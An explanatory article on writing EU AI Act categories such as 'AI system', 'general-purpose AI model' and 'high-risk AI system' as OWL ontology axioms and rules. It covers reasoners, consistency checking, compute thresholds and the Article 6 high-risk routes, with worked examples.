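# Encoding AI regulation categories in formal ontologies and checking them for consistency

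## Legal categories, ontologies and reasoners

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, written so that software can draw conclusions from it. Medicine has used ontologies for years to organize large vocabularies, and a smaller line of work now applies them to AI law. Researchers write categories such as "AI system", "general-purpose AI model" and "high-risk AI system" in a logical language so that a program can sort a particular product into the right category, explain the classification, and find contradictions between the definitions. The main test case is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, because so much of it depends on how a system is categorized.

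### What hangs on a category

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts CVs for an employer as an example of a high-risk use. If the software is classified as high-risk, Articles 8 to 15 of the Act apply, and the provider must, among other things, manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) contrasts these comprehensive duties with the few that apply to minimal-risk and limited-risk systems. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for the lowest risk tier.

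*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR relies on qualitative thresholds, whereas the AI Act has distinct categories that directly fix the legal requirements. A small disagreement over a definition can therefore determine whether a whole set of duties applies, and Article 99 of the AI Act sets penalties for breaching them.

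According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *The EU AI Act*, the Act's application depends on the technology, its use and the role of the operator. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, are high-risk depends on their application domain and not on their architecture. A tool built on a language model can fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, when the customer is a police force, while the same model used to write product descriptions would not.

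Roles can also change. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than personal, non-professional activity. If a deployer changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk, Article 25 makes the deployer its provider, with a provider's duties. To represent this change, an encoding has to describe companies and purposes as well as software.

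### The AI Act in outline

The Act opens with its scope and definitions. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which shows the original wording, lists 68 definitions. Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, "nudification" apps. Article 6 defines two groups of high-risk AI systems. The first covers systems that are products under the EU product laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the uses in Annex III, such as scoring exams or screening job applicants. Article 6(3) exempts systems in this second group that pose no significant risk of harm, unless they profile people, and lawyers call this exception the filter. Article 50 adds transparency duties for chatbots, synthetic media and a few other cases, and most remaining systems carry few obligations.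 General-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run, have their own chapter and duties, however they are used.

The usual four-level pyramid (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk) simplifies the Act's categories, because the duties for high-risk systems vary. For products under Section B of Annex I, including machinery, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the sector's own law is meant to supply most of the requirements.

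The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page lists. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models, apart from its fines, since 2 August 2025. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to these dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 6, except for a paragraph on guidelines, applies from the same dates as the duties it triggers. In December 2026, a provider who classifies a CV sorter as high-risk is therefore preparing for a rule that does not yet apply.

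### An ontology of musical instruments

Most people who build ontologies write them in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). OWL is based on description logics, a family of logics that limit what one can express so that a computer can answer the main questions. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (Lambrix, 2019) lists four components of an ontology, which in OWL are called classes (kinds of thing), individuals (particular things), properties (relations between things) and axioms (statements taken as true in the ontology).

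An orchestra's storeroom is enough to show all four. The individuals are the objects on the shelves, item 17 and item 23, say. The classes include *Violin*, *Piano* and *StringInstrument*. One property, *hasPart*, links an instrument to its parts, and another, *soundedBy*, links it to the action that makes it sound. Four axioms tie these together:

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Violin ⊑ Instrument ⊓ ∃hasPart.String | Every violin is an instrument with at least one string |
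| Piano ⊑ Instrument ⊓ ∃hasPart.String ⊓ ∃soundedBy.Striking | Every piano is an instrument with at least one string, and striking makes it sound |
| StringInstrument ≡ Instrument ⊓ ∃hasPart.String | The string instruments are exactly the instruments with at least one string |
| PercussionInstrument ≡ Instrument ⊓ ∃soundedBy.Striking | The percussion instruments are exactly the instruments that sound by striking |

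Writing A ⊑ B means that every member of A is also a member of B. Writing A ≡ B adds the converse, so meeting the condition B is enough for membership in A.

These four axioms form the terminology, or TBox. They would be the same for any orchestra. Facts about this storeroom go into a separate part, the ABox: item 17 is a violin; item 23 is an instrument, it has a part s, and s is a string. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) defines an ontology as this pair, written (T, A).

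A statute can be divided the same way. The definitions in Article 3 and the conditions in Article 6 belong in the TBox, and the facts about one company's CV sorter belong in the ABox. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation, so the provider, which has the most to lose from a high-risk result, supplies one of the most important entries in the ABox.

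### What a reasoner does

A reasoner is software that derives what follows from the axioms and the facts. To say precisely what "follows" means, logicians use interpretations. An interpretation I picks a non-empty set of objects and assigns to every class C a subset Cᴵ of it, to every property a set of pairs, and to every individual a one of the objects, aᴵ. It satisfies C ⊑ D if Cᴵ ⊆ Dᴵ, and it satisfies the fact that a belongs to C if aᴵ ∈ Cᴵ. A model is an interpretation that satisfies every axiom and every fact. One can think of it as a possible state of the world that fits everything in the ontology. The reasoner's main tasks are all questions about models:

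- Subsumption: is Cᴵ ⊆ Dᴵ in every model? If so, D subsumes C.
- Instance checking: is aᴵ ∈ Cᴵ in every model? If so, a belongs to C.
- Satisfiability: is there at least one model in which Cᴵ is not empty?
- Consistency: is there a model at all?

In the storeroom example, the reasoner infers that *StringInstrument* subsumes *Violin*, because every violin has a string and having a string is enough to make something a string instrument. Item 17, a violin, is therefore a string instrument. So is item 23, which has a string but had not been placed in any class narrower than *Instrument*. If the third axiom used ⊑ instead of ≡, having a string would be necessary but not sufficient for being a string instrument, and the reasoner could not classify item 23 as one. Anyone who encodes a legal definition must likewise choose whether its conditions are only necessary or also sufficient. Whether item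 23 is also a percussion instrument remains open, because OWL treats missing facts as unknown rather than false.

Now suppose the author adds a fifth axiom, that nothing is both a string instrument and a percussion instrument. Every piano has strings, which makes it a string instrument, and sounds by striking, which makes it a percussion instrument. No model can now contain a piano, so *Piano* is an unsatisfiable class. The ontology is still consistent, because a storeroom without pianos satisfies all five axioms. It becomes inconsistent only when someone records that item 40 is a piano, because no model can satisfy both that record and the axioms.

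The difference between these two faults is easy to overlook, and it means that definitions can be broken long before a case reveals the problem. Such mistakes occur in practice. Lambrix mentions that researchers found 144 unsatisfiable classes in TAMBIS, a bioinformatics ontology. This is a reason to check the terminology before any case arises. *Knowledge representation and processing methods in Semantic Web* (2015) describes the usual order, in which the reasoner first confirms that every defined class is satisfiable and computes the class hierarchy, then checks that the facts are consistent with the terminology, and finally finds the most specific classes to which each individual belongs. Description logicians call computing the hierarchy "classification" and the last step "realization", but lawyers who talk about classifying an AI system mean realization.

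A reasoner can find the clash over pianos but cannot determine which axiom is wrong. One could drop the fifth axiom, or define string instruments as those that players bow or pluck. Deleting the statement that pianos have strings would repair the logic just as well, even though the statement is true. Lambrix warns that purely logical repair tools may select a solution that is correct in logic but wrong about the domain, so an expert has to choose the repair, and for a statute that expert is a lawyer.

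The AI Act's risk levels can overlap, although the risk pyramid may suggest that they are mutually exclusive. When Schnitzer and colleagues turned the Act's classification rules into software, they had to allow one system to be both high-risk under Article 6 and limited-risk under Article 50. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and ranks them would plausibly be both, and an ontology that declared the levels mutually exclusive could not classify it that way without contradiction.

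### Taxonomies, ontologies and rule bases

Unlike a formal ontology, a taxonomy lists kinds, often in a hierarchy, without logical conditions for belonging to them. Annex XIV, part of the AI Act since July 2026, is a taxonomy. It is a table of codes that show which AI systems a given certification body is competent to assess. For example, code AIB 0203 stands for emotion recognition systems, but the table does not define them. Article 3(39) defines them as AI systems whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. An ontology would include that condition, so a reasoner could classify a system as an emotion recognition system from its purpose and data, even if the vendor called it an "engagement monitor".

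Writing out such conditions can expose problems that are hard to see in a list. Annex XIV has a code, AIH 0205, for systems that learn from their environment, except those under AIH 0401. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that fall under no other code, "including Agentic AI". Placing an agent that learns from its environment under either code rules out the other, so the text, read literally, allows either answer. A consistency check would not flag this, because the axioms can be satisfied either way, and the reasoner could not derive either code. A human reader would probably choose AIH 0401 because it mentions agentic AI. That interpretation is sensible, but the encoder would have to add it.

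A rule base consists of if-then statements, such as "if a system has a use in Annex III and the filter does not apply, then it is high-risk." The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* contains something close to a rule base, a checklist of six questions that runs from "Is the system an AI system?" through the two routes and the filter to the transitional rules. Rules handle exceptions and sequences well, and they can be marked up in LegalRuleML, an XML standard for legal rules. But they usually don't define their own terms, so a person has to decide whether a system "performs profiling" and enter the answer.

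A study by Schnitzer and colleagues shows how much work is left to the person applying the categories. They wrote the Act's scheme as a decision tree, had two legal experts check it, and gave it to 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Eleven used it under observation on their own real projects, and 67 used it alone while the software logged their behaviour. Users repeatedly had trouble interpreting the legal definitions and the scope of the regulation, and explanations and worked examples helped. The study covered only one company, so the result may not hold everywhere, but it suggests that getting the branching right is easier than interpreting the terms. An ontology can reduce that difficulty by breaking a term into conditions that are easier to judge, though a person still has to judge them.

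### Three meanings of "auditable"

Advocates of formal encoding often promise that it makes classification auditable. "Auditable" covers at least three properties, and an encoding can have one without the others.

One benefit is traceability, which lets a reader follow each conclusion back to the legal text that supports it. The Act creates a demand for this. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* text, a provider who concludes that an Annex III system is not high-risk must document that assessment before putting the system on the market and show it to national authorities on request. The decision tree in *Self-Service or Not?* provides coarse traceability by putting an article number beside every question. An ontology could go further by attaching a provision to every axiom, so that a proof would also list the provisions it relies on.

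Reasoners also give repeatable results, since the same facts always lead to the same answer. Description logic systems usually offer sound and complete reasoning, which means that they derive only what follows and, given time, all of it. Two such reasoners with the same ontology cannot disagree. Language models offer no such guarantee. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports a language-model-based system that labels descriptions of AI systems with risk levels. On the high-risk class it had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.88, so about 18 in 100 of its high-risk labels were wrong and it missed about 12 in 100 of the true cases. Those figures measure accuracy rather than repeatability, and an ontology with a bad axiom is wrong every time. The paper also remarks that the choice of keywords in a description could change the label between the two lowest risk levels, which is more relevant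 to repeatability. EU legislators care about repeatability too, and in the recitals of the amending regulation they warn of divergent interpretation and uneven application across member states. But a reasoner guarantees agreement only once the facts are settled. Two compliance officers who disagree about whether a tool "materially" influences a hiring decision will enter different facts and get different results.

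The last property is contradiction detection. As the piano example showed, software can establish that a set of definitions and facts cannot all be true. Paper checklists and lawyers' memoranda have no equivalent. The other two properties also depend on contradiction detection, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An inconsistent encoding of the AI Act would therefore allow valid derivations both that the CV sorter is high-risk and that it is not, and would produce the same two answers on every run.

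## Writing "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" as OWL classes

Most duties in the AI Act attach to an AI system or to a general-purpose AI model, so an encoding has to begin with those two definitions. Article 3(1) defines an AI system in one sentence, and the Future of Life Institute's marked-up text of Article 3 shows that the July 2026 amendment did not change it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the sentence into seven elements, six of which can each be expressed as an axiom. In the table, ⊓ stands for "and", ⊔ for "or", and ∃uses.C for the things that use at least one C.

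| Element of Article 3(1) | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "machine-based system" | AISystem ⊑ MachineBasedSystem | Every AI system is a machine-based system |
| 2. "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | AISystem ⊑ ∃designedFor.AutonomousOperation | Its designers meant it to run with some independence from people |
| 3. "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | none | It may keep learning in use, or not |
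| 4. "for explicit or implicit objectives" | AISystem ⊑ ∃hasObjective.(ExplicitObjective ⊔ ImplicitObjective) | It has at least one objective, explicit or implicit |
| 5. "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | AISystem ⊑ ∃uses.InferredMethod; InferredMethod ⊑ ∃derivedFrom.Input | It uses at least one inferred method, and every such method comes from input |
| 6. "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Prediction ⊑ Output; Content ⊑ Output; Recommendation ⊑ Output; Decision ⊑ Output | All four are kinds of output |
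| 7. "can influence physical or virtual environments" | AISystem ⊑ ∃uses.(InferredMethod ⊓ ∃generates.(Output ⊓ ∃canInfluence.Environment)) | An inferred method generates an output that can influence an environment |

The first element excludes very little. The Commission counts quantum computers as machine-based, and even biological or organic systems if they provide computational capacity, so anyone encoding the definition should not add an axiom that no machine is an organism.

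Writing an axiom for "varying levels of autonomy" exposes an ambiguity. The phrase could mean that each system has to run at several levels, which would be AISystem ⊑ ≥2 hasAutonomyLevel, or only that the level differs from one system to the next. The Commission takes the second, weaker reading. A system qualifies if it produces its output by itself, even if a person has to type in the inputs, and only systems under full manual control are excluded. The Commission's guidelines are vague about how much independence is enough, with "some degree" in one paragraph and "some reasonable degree" in another. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the safety of automated driving, criticizes the Act for leaving the degree undefined. A person therefore has to decide what belongs in *AutonomousOperation*.

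Objectives are explicit if the developer encodes them directly, for instance as a cost function to minimize, and implicit if one can deduce them from the system's behaviour. Almost any program's behaviour suggests some objective, so this condition rarely excludes anything either. Objectives still need their own property, because Recital 12, which explains the definition, separates them from the system's intended purpose, and the high-risk rules depend on purpose. In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. An ontology that used one property for both would apply the high-risk test to the wrong facts.

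### "May" and "such as"

The third element has no axiom because "may" imposes no condition. The obvious candidate, AISystem ⊑ ∃exhibits.Adaptiveness, would require every AI system to keep learning after deployment, and a system whose weights never change in use would drop out of the Act. A more careful encoder might write that every AI system either exhibits adaptiveness or does not: AISystem ⊑ C ⊔ ¬C, where C is short for ∃exhibits.Adaptiveness and ¬ means "not". Buchheit, Donini and Schaerf, in *Decidable Reasoning in Terminological Knowledge Representation Systems*, define these symbols. If Δ is the set of all objects in an interpretation, ¬C stands for everything in Δ outside Cᴵ, and ⊔ stands for union, so

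(C ⊔ ¬C)ᴵ = Cᴵ ∪ (Δ \ Cᴵ) = Δ.

The axiom is true in every interpretation, so omitting it changes nothing. In law, the phrase blocks the argument that software without self-learning is not AI. An ontology blocks that argument by not making self-learning a condition. The class of adaptive systems is still worth including in the vocabulary, since Annex XIV has a code for systems that learn from their environment.

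The four axioms in the table put the Act's examples under *Output*. The ontology should not include the converse, Output ⊑ Prediction ⊔ Content ⊔ Recommendation ⊔ Decision, because the Act introduces these examples with "such as", which leaves the list open. The Commission comes close to closing it when it writes that outputs "belong to four broad categories". Suppose a system turns documents into vectors of numbers that another program uses for search. With the closed list, the reasoner would conclude that each vector is one of the four without being able to determine which, and the ontology would become inconsistent if someone recorded that a vector was none of them. If the list is left open, the reasoner can classify the vector simply as an output. The ontology also should not make the four classes disjoint, because the Commission notes that a recommendation becomes a decision when software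 applies it automatically, and that generated content can be described technically as a sequence of predictions.

The last axiom nests its conditions so that a single method must meet both, which is how the sentence in Article 3(1) reads. Suppose a hand-written program moves the ram of a factory press, and a small neural network in the press writes wear forecasts to a file nobody opens. The press uses an inferred method and generates outputs that influence the physical world, so it would satisfy two separate conditions. It fails the nested version because the inferred method doesn't generate those outputs, if one grants that the unread file influences nothing.

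### What counts as inferring

A payroll program runs on a machine, works overnight without supervision, has the objective of computing salaries correctly, and produces outputs that change people's bank balances. Only the fifth element of the definition, the capability to infer, can keep it out of the Act. The Commission calls this capability a "key, indispensable condition", and *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's point that conventional software may satisfy all the other elements. Yet the Act does not specify how much inference is enough, because its drafters wanted the definition to keep up with the technology.

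The first draft of the EU AI Act would have been easier to encode because an annex listed the techniques it covered, and a union of classes could have represented them. The list included machine learning, general statistical procedures and optimization methods. Critics objected that it covered a great deal of conventional software, and the final text dropped it. Recital 12 now names two families of techniques that enable inference, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", and excludes systems that run only on rules written by people.

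Expert systems fit both descriptions, since people write their rules and software draws inferences from them. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, and it mentions ontologies and deductive engines in the same passage. On that reading, a compliance tool that used an OWL reasoner to classify products under Article 3(1) would plausibly be an AI system itself. *What's Really Different with AI?* objects that any sufficiently complex rule-based system could count as inferring.

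An encoder can leave *InferredMethod* undefined, as a primitive class, and someone must then decide whether it applies to each product and enter the answer by hand. If the encoder defines the class instead, the ontology contains the encoder's own interpretation of the law, which no court has endorsed.

A scale proposed by Poretschkin suggests a compromise. It has five levels, which depend on how far data shape the mapping from inputs to outputs:

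- Level 0: people fix the mapping completely.
- Level 1: people fix its form and data only set the numbers in it, as in logistic regression.
- Level 2: data select among structures that people specified in advance.
- Level 3: data build the structure, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree.
- Level 4: data also determine the features that the system works with, as in deep neural networks.

Levels 3 and 4 fit the recital's phrase about deriving models from data. Logistic regression could fall on either side, and level 2 is somewhere in between. One can encode the clear cases and leave the others alone:

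Level3Method ⊔ Level4Method ⊑ InferredMethod

Level0Method ⊓ ¬KnowledgeBasedMethod ⊑ ¬InferredMethod

The second axiom needs its exception because the scale covers only learning systems, so without the exception the axiom would exclude every expert system. A fuller encoding would also have to account for the kinds of system the Commission's guidelines exclude. But these two axioms already let the reasoner classify a neural network as an AI system and a hand-written fee table as not one, while leaving logistic regression undecided. That seems better than a full definition, because the reasoner leaves cases undecided roughly where the law does.

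Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and banks often do it with logistic regression. The finished product can be a table of points. In Poretschkin's example, a monthly income of 10,000 or more adds 5 points, and two or more payments 30 to 59 days late subtract 29. Adding up points is a level 0 operation. Whether the scorecard is an AI system depends on how the bank arrived at the numbers, including how much of the work its experts did by hand, so the ABox has to describe the development process as well as the product.

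The class *Input* also needs to include training data and, for expert systems, the knowledge that people encode. The European Commission places the inferring mainly in the phase when developers build the system, and in that phase a network learns from training data. Article 3(29) defines training data separately from input data, which Article 3(33) defines as the data from which a system produces an output. If an encoder reused the input data class for the fifth element, the axiom InferredMethod ⊑ ∃derivedFrom.InputData would be false of any network whose developers trained it once and then froze it.

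### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The axioms about *AISystem* in the table give necessary conditions, which every AI system meets. Suppose the ABox records that a CV sorter is machine-based, that its designers meant it to run unattended, that its objective is to minimize ranking errors, and that it uses a deep neural network whose rankings influence a recruitment database. The sorter meets every condition in the table, but the reasoner still cannot conclude that it is an AI system. Similarly, the reasoner could not have placed item 23 among the string instruments if that axiom had been only a one-way implication.

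For that conclusion the conditions have to be sufficient too, so the encoder has to join them into one definition with ≡:

AISystem ≡ MachineBasedSystem ⊓ ∃designedFor.AutonomousOperation ⊓ ∃hasObjective.(ExplicitObjective ⊔ ImplicitObjective) ⊓ ∃uses.(InferredMethod ⊓ ∃generates.(Output ⊓ ∃canInfluence.Environment))

Now the reasoner classifies the CV sorter as an AI system. With the one-way version, it could only infer that something is not an AI system, such as a fee calculator that the ABox records as using no inferred method.

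The choice also changes the effect of a mistake. Suppose an encoder makes a condition too loose, for example by counting any automatic calculation as an inferred method. The one-way version then only excludes less than it should, while the equivalence classifies ordinary payroll programs as AI systems.

Article 3 introduces its definitions with the word "means", which favours the equivalence. But in its guidelines, the European Commission warns against applying the definition of "AI system" mechanically and concludes that no automatic determination is possible. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the warning still needs an answer. The best answer is probably that the equivalence automates only the last step, after somebody has judged whether the system is autonomous enough and whether it infers. Anyone who disagrees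 with those judgements can still challenge them.

### Encoding Article 3(63)

The definition of a general-purpose AI model causes trouble from its first noun. Such a model is "an AI model" that meets further conditions, but the Act does not define "AI model". This is a common gap. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected definitions from academic papers, laws and standards and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model" and its relatives. *AIModel* therefore has to be primitive, and the definition becomes:

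GeneralPurposeAIModel ≡ AIModel ⊓ ∃displays.SignificantGenerality ⊓ ∃performsCompetently.WideRangeOfTasks ⊓ ∃canJoin.VarietyOfDownstreamSystems ⊓ ¬PreMarketResearchModel

In words, a general-purpose AI model is an AI model that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of various other systems or applications, unless it is a research model not yet placed on the market. Two other phrases in Article 3(63) add no condition, because the definition covers models "including where" they are trained by self-supervision (on unlabelled data, for instance by predicting the next word) and "regardless of" how they reach the market.

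In OWL, the expression ≥n performs describes everything that performs at least n different tasks. Using it to encode "a wide range of distinct tasks" requires choosing a value for n, which the Act doesn't specify. It also requires deciding whether translating from French and translating from German are one task or two.

The exception for research models ends when the developer places the model on the market, but a plain OWL class has no dates. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* is also slightly stricter than the article, because it exempts only models whose "sole purpose" before they are placed on the market is research, development and prototyping.

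### The criterion of 10²³ operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give developers an "indicative criterion" meant to be easier to check. A model meets it if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

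Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. For many large language models it is roughly

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Recital 98 associates generality with models of at least a billion parameters and a large amount of data. By this formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

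The number will tempt an encoder, because OWL can compare numbers and has no way to measure generality:

GeneralPurposeAIModel ≡ AIModel ⊓ ∃trainingFLOP.[> 10²³] ⊓ ∃canGenerate.(Language ⊔ ImageFromText ⊔ VideoFromText)

This equivalence misstates the guidelines in both directions. First, it classifies a model that only transcribes speech and was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as a general-purpose AI model, because the model produces text and its training compute is ten times the threshold. The Commission uses the same example and concludes that the model is not general-purpose because it is competent at only a narrow set of tasks. If the ontology also contains the definition from Article 3(63) and records that the model lacks significant generality, the reasoner derives both that the model belongs to the class and that it does not.

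Suppose a company trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, many of them written by a much larger model. It drafts letters, translates, writes code and answers questions competently. Its training compute counts as 6 × 10²² FLOP, because the compute that went into the larger model does not count towards this threshold. The equivalence therefore excludes the small model if the ontology allows only one compute figure per model. Otherwise the reasoner cannot rule out a second, higher figure that nobody has entered. Under the guidelines, however, the model is general-purpose, because a model that misses the criterion still qualifies if, exceptionally, it displays the required generality and competence.

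The sample of models that the Commission used to set the threshold contains similar mismatches. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the size in recital 98, but training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters, but training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it. If someone encoded recital 98 as a sufficient condition alongside the strict equivalence, the larger model would produce a contradiction, assuming that it was trained by self-supervision and that 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data.

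The inputs to the criterion are also less definite than they look. Providers' compute estimates may be off by 30%, so if a provider reports 9 × 10²², the true figure could be 1.17 × 10²³, which is above the threshold. The Commission counts a music generator as producing speech because it sings lyrics, but excludes it if it can only generate music.

An earlier draft was better suited to encoding. It had a threshold of 10²² FLOP, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes, and it made compute and modality a rebuttable presumption, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A presumption holds until someone rebuts it, whereas an indicative criterion is only evidence, and OWL has no operator for "usually". The safest encoding gives the criterion its own class, *MeetsComputeCriterion*, defined by the right-hand side of the equivalence above, with no axiom that links it to *GeneralPurposeAIModel*.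 Software can then flag models that meet the criterion so that a person can judge their generality.

A literal encoding of the exception would also fail. The Commission says that if "a general-purpose AI model" meets the criterion but lacks generality, it is not a general-purpose AI model. But every general-purpose AI model has generality, so the exception would never apply. The encoder has to read the first mention as "AI model", as a human reader would.

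### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

Article 51(2) attaches a consequence to a larger number. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* text, the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and a model with such capabilities counts as one with systemic risk. Unlike the guidelines, this provision is binding, and it works in one direction only. A model below the threshold can still have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate one itself. An inclusion therefore comes much closer to the law than an equivalence would:

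GeneralPurposeAIModel ⊓ ∃cumulativeFLOP.[> 10²⁵] ⊑ SystemicRiskModel

The presumption fails only when a provider rebuts it. According to the European Commission, the provider has to supply the evidence and must meet the extra obligations while the Commission considers it. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class. An encoder can express this by adding ⊓ ¬∃hasDecision.Acceptance to the left-hand side of the axiom. The ontology's maintainer can then ask the provider for the decision, whereas the exception to the 10²³ criterion requires a fresh judgement about what a model can do. The encoder should not add that an acceptance permanently excludes a model from *SystemicRiskModel*, because the Commission may still designate it later on other grounds.

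The 10²³ and 10²⁵ thresholds need separate properties because they include different compute. The 10²³ figure includes only operations that directly update the model's parameters. The 10²⁵ figure also includes other compute, such as that used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

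Both figures belong to a model, so the encoder has to know how many models there are. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a base model and its chat version are a single individual with two names. Buchheit and colleagues assume that different names always refer to different individuals. In OWL, two names can refer to the same individual, and an encoder can declare that they do. If each name has a different cumulative figure and the ontology allows only one per model, that declaration produces a contradiction. The contradiction is useful because the presumption depends on a single total.

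### Models as parts of systems

The names suggest that a general-purpose AI model is a kind of AI system. Recital 97 rules this out: models are essential components of AI systems, but they become systems only with further components, such as a user interface. The encoding needs an axiom that keeps the classes apart, with ⊥ for the class that has no members:

AIModel ⊓ AISystem ⊑ ⊥

If *AISystem* and *GeneralPurposeAIModel* are declared disjoint, adding GeneralPurposeAIModel ⊑ AISystem makes *GeneralPurposeAIModel* unsatisfiable, meaning that it can have no instances. Without the disjointness axiom, the mistake would go unnoticed, and the rules for AI systems would extend to sets of weights on their own.

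Article 3(66) provides the proper link between the two classes. It defines a general-purpose AI system as an AI system that builds on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes:

GeneralPurposeAISystem ≡ AISystem ⊓ ∃basedOn.GeneralPurposeAIModel ⊓ ∃canServe.VarietyOfPurposes

A chatbot that takes any question is a general-purpose AI system. A CV sorter built on the same model is also an AI system, but it is not general-purpose if it can only screen applicants. The AI Act Service Desk explains that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface, which makes it an AI system too. When a company puts its own model into its own chatbot, the ABox needs separate individuals for the model and the chatbot, joined by *basedOn*, because the obligations for models continue to apply alongside those for systems.

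A Chinese court has also had to distinguish an AI system from its underlying model. In the AlienChat case, Sun and colleagues report, the court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material but found no fault with the model, because components of the application had elicited the output.

The equivalence for *AISystem* does not yet separate systems from models. A model running on a server seems to meet all of its conditions, so a careful record of one could make it both a model and a system, which is a contradiction. Adding ∃hasComponent.Interface to the definition prevents this, although recital 97 mentions the interface only as an example. Sun and colleagues similarly define a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. However, they intend these definitions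 for today's neural networks. Expert systems have no trained parameters, so an encoder who adopted the definitions and also wrote, following the recital, that every AI system has a model as a component would exclude expert systems from the Act. To avoid this, the encoder has to either include bodies of encoded knowledge in *AIModel* or leave out the axiom that every system has a model.

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose only for AI systems, so the ontology can also include the axiom ∃hasIntendedPurpose.⊤ ⊑ AISystem, where ⊤ is the class of everything, which means that anything with an intended purpose is an AI system. If a compliance officer enters a purpose for a bare model, the reasoner infers that the model is a system and reports a contradiction before anyone applies the high-risk test to the model by mistake.

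## The high-risk test as rules with exceptions

Most of the definitions in Article 3 are lists of conditions that must all hold. Article 6, which determines whether an AI system is high-risk, instead states a general rule, exempts some systems from it, and then withdraws the exemption for some of them. OWL handles that pattern badly, because in OWL new information never removes an earlier conclusion. Many researchers who encode law therefore use logics in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one.

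### The product route

Under the amended text of Article 6, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, an AI system can become high-risk by two routes. The product route, in Article 6(1), has two conditions, and both must hold. The system must itself be a product under one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Those laws must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product. With a comma for "and" and → for "if … then", this gives two rules:

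RegulatedProduct(x), NeedsThirdPartyCheck(x) → HighRiskByProduct(x)

SafetyComponent(x, y), RegulatedProduct(y), NeedsThirdPartyCheck(y) → HighRiskByProduct(x)

In the second rule, the check applies to the product y and the conclusion applies to the AI system x. A rule that applied both to x would miss every safety component that needs no check of its own.

The hard term here is "safety component", whose definition the European Union amended in July 2026. It now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger the health and safety of persons or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that are used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, automation or convenience. Article 6(1b), which opens with "Notwithstanding", brings back any of these systems whose failure would endanger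 health and safety.

Two examples from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) fit these paragraphs, although the draft predates them. Software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to improve energy efficiency, so Article 6(1a) would exclude it. But if the appliance is designed so that a software fault could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, Article 6(1b) makes the software a safety component. Software that only plans heating times around a family's habits stays excluded, because its failure causes only discomfort or a higher bill.

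In a third, harder case, a fault in an optimiser could flood an empty cellar but could not hurt anyone. The definition mentions danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". The optimiser is a safety component if that phrase is short for the definition's wording, but it may not be if the phrase is taken literally. Anyone encoding the rule has to choose one of these readings.

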